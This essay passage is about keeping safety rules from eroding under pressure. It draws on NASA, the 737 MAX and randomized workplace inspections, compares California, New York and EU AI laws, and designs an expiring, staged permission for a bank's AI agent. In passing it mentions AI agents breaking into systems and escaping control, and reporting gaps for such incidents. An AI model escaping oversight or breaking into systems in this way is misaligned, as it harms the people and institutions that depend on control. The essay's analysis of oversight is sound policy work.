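OpenAI followed its framework in August 2026 and slowed work on Astra. By then the danger was specific, and the Hugging Face break-in had happened a few weeks earlier. Anthropic dropped its promise when the evidence of danger was ambiguous and keeping the promise would probably have required a very large sacrifice. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a rule that holds only when the danger is already obvious won't do much to prevent drift.

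### Engineers who don't answer for the schedule

When the people under pressure can rewrite a rule, one remedy is to give someone else control of it. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA create an independent authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and approve every exception to them. Its staff would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer, and later reorganized it so that engineering and safety staff could appeal a project manager's decisions to higher management.

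In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both refused to approve the launch because they were worried about foam on a part of the fuel tank that had not yet been redesigned. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July.

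The objectors' independence did not stop the launch, and one safe flight is weak evidence about whether Griffin was right. But their objection reached the person making the decision, which had not happened in 1986 or 2003, and he had to overrule it openly. The objectors also had time to think about what would happen if they were right.

### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee.

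Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down. As Barkett and colleagues describe, Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare situations, then gave it more power over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. Boeing assessed each change and found it acceptable. When FAA engineers raised concerns about the certification, their own managers overruled them. Faulty sensor readings then set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

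Barkett and colleagues write that decades of mostly successful collaboration had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of verifying its work. This fits the claim that success erodes caution better than Anthropic's case does, although it was the regulator that became less cautious. Boeing's conduct is better explained by production pressure from Airbus's competing aircraft.

Delegation isn't the full explanation either, because a regulator can have an accurate estimate of a risk and still not act on it. After the first crash, the FAA made its own estimate that an uncorrected 737 MAX fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

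The FAA took over the final approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume approving them in alternate weeks, which allows the FAA to compare Boeing's inspections with its own.

Outside evaluators still need an invitation from AI developers. Anthropic's embedded evaluators can probably see more than most regulators could, but only because the company lets them. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who don't depend on a developer's cooperation or funding.

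### Inspections chosen at random

Case studies can't show how much difference an outside check makes, but there is one unusually good experiment on workplace safety. California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

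The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business. Because workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, it is hard to attribute the difference to careful employers welcoming inspectors.

This carries over to AI only partly. The inspectors were looking for familiar hazards, such as a missing guard on a saw, and could fine employers for breaking established rules. Nobody has an equally settled list of hazards for AI agents. The experiment also measured fairly common injuries, not rare disasters. If inspections cut the risk of a disaster by the same 9.4%, a 1% annual risk would fall to about 0.9%, a worthwhile reduction but too small to detect. Finally, the study compared inspection with no inspection, so it doesn't show whether an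 independent inspector is better than a good internal one.

The random selection may be the most useful part to copy, because it makes an inspection as likely after a success as after a failure. There are too few leading AI developers to choose among at random, but a regulator could randomly select which of their training runs and evaluations to inspect. A random check might have found Anthropic's April break-in before July.

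### The law in December 2026

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The main American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law also takes effect in 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the most powerful ones can comply.

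| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developer publishes it and must follow it | Developer publishes it | Under the code, developer gives it to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary where needed |
| Changes to the framework | Published with reasons within 30 days | Largely follows California | Under the code, sent to the AI Office within five business days |
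| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state requirements for frameworks apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) is the source for the information on New York's fines.

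SB 53 brings a voluntary promise closer to a real precommitment, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. But the developer writes the framework, chooses the thresholds and can change both. It can loosen a rule and wait up to 30 days to explain why. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and Anthropic published its reasons the same day. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for meeting its legal obligations, so California may not be able to enforce a promise in the company's voluntary policy.

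GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, and it can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

Reporting rules don't cover some near misses. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. New York's law seems to have a similar gap. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Companies may therefore not have to report an agent that escapes and hurts nobody, although this is the kind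 of warning a regulator would most like to have early. New York also exempts the reports from its public records law, which may make companies more candid but keeps other developers from learning from them.

The July incidents have already led to proposals for stricter rules. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In New York, a proposed second RAISE Act would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Neither had become law by early December.

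### A permission that runs out

An organization can write a better rule than most of these without waiting for a regulator. The bank could release its agent in stages, with a numerical test, or gate, before each one.

Suppose the directors will let the agent freeze accounts by itself once they are 95% confident that it wrongly freezes fewer than 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 recommendations without an error would be enough. But a very good agent, with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, would make at least one error and fail that test about 26% of the time. If the directors allow one error, they need 4,750 recommendations for the same confidence, and the good agent fails 8% of the time.

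| True rate of serious errors | Chance of passing (4,750 cases, at most one error) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 500 | under 0.1% |

The directors also have to decide in advance what happens after a failure. If the team can restart the count whenever the agent makes a mistake, even an agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 will eventually produce 3,000 clean cases in a row, after about 19,000 cases on average. So a failed test should lead to a diagnosis and a repair, and a second failure should go to someone outside the project.

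The whole rule might look like this:

1. The agent recommends and people decide. At 500 recommendations a day, it reaches 4,750 in about ten working days.
2. If it passes, it may freeze accounts by itself, but separate software stops it after 500 in a day.
3. The permission expires after 90 days, or as soon as the supplier changes the model. The agent then goes back to making recommendations.
4. To renew the permission, reviewers re-examine 4,750 recent decisions chosen at random. At two minutes each, that takes about 158 hours. After a change of model, the agent starts again at the first step.

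The daily limit exists because the gate can't detect a disaster that happens once in a million decisions. If the agent tries to lock out 30,000 customers one day, the limit will stop it at 500. Raising the limit would require a stricter gate. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 on the same terms, the bank would need 47,500 cases, or 95 working days.

Forgotten permissions usually stay in force, as a programmer's auto-approval rule does. The bank agent's permission has an expiry date, so it ends if everyone at the bank forgets about the agent.

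### What the rules cost

This caution has drawbacks even when the agent is excellent. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 29% chance of failing at least one of four renewals. If the supplier changes the model six times a year, the agent will spend about 57 working days a year waiting for permission, and some of those new models will make fewer mistakes than the reviewers do. With driverless cars, people die because of such delays.

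Rules fixed in advance can also keep the wrong check in place. Anthropic's first policy named placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work on its own. Its staff replaced them with tasks they considered better, then had to list the change as a possible breach of the policy. Karnofsky worries that the company's security rules drew effort towards protecting its models from theft and away from duller work that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. He also says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy in 2023 had he known how hard it would be to revise. Companies will promise less if every revision is seen as a betrayal.

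A better arrangement would make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. At present Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and a new version of the rules can take effect on the day the company publishes it. A company could keep that procedure for stricter rules but require 60 days' public notice, with the test results attached, before it relaxes one. The notice period would delay some sensible changes, but it would also prevent anyone from relaxing a check in the week after a major success.
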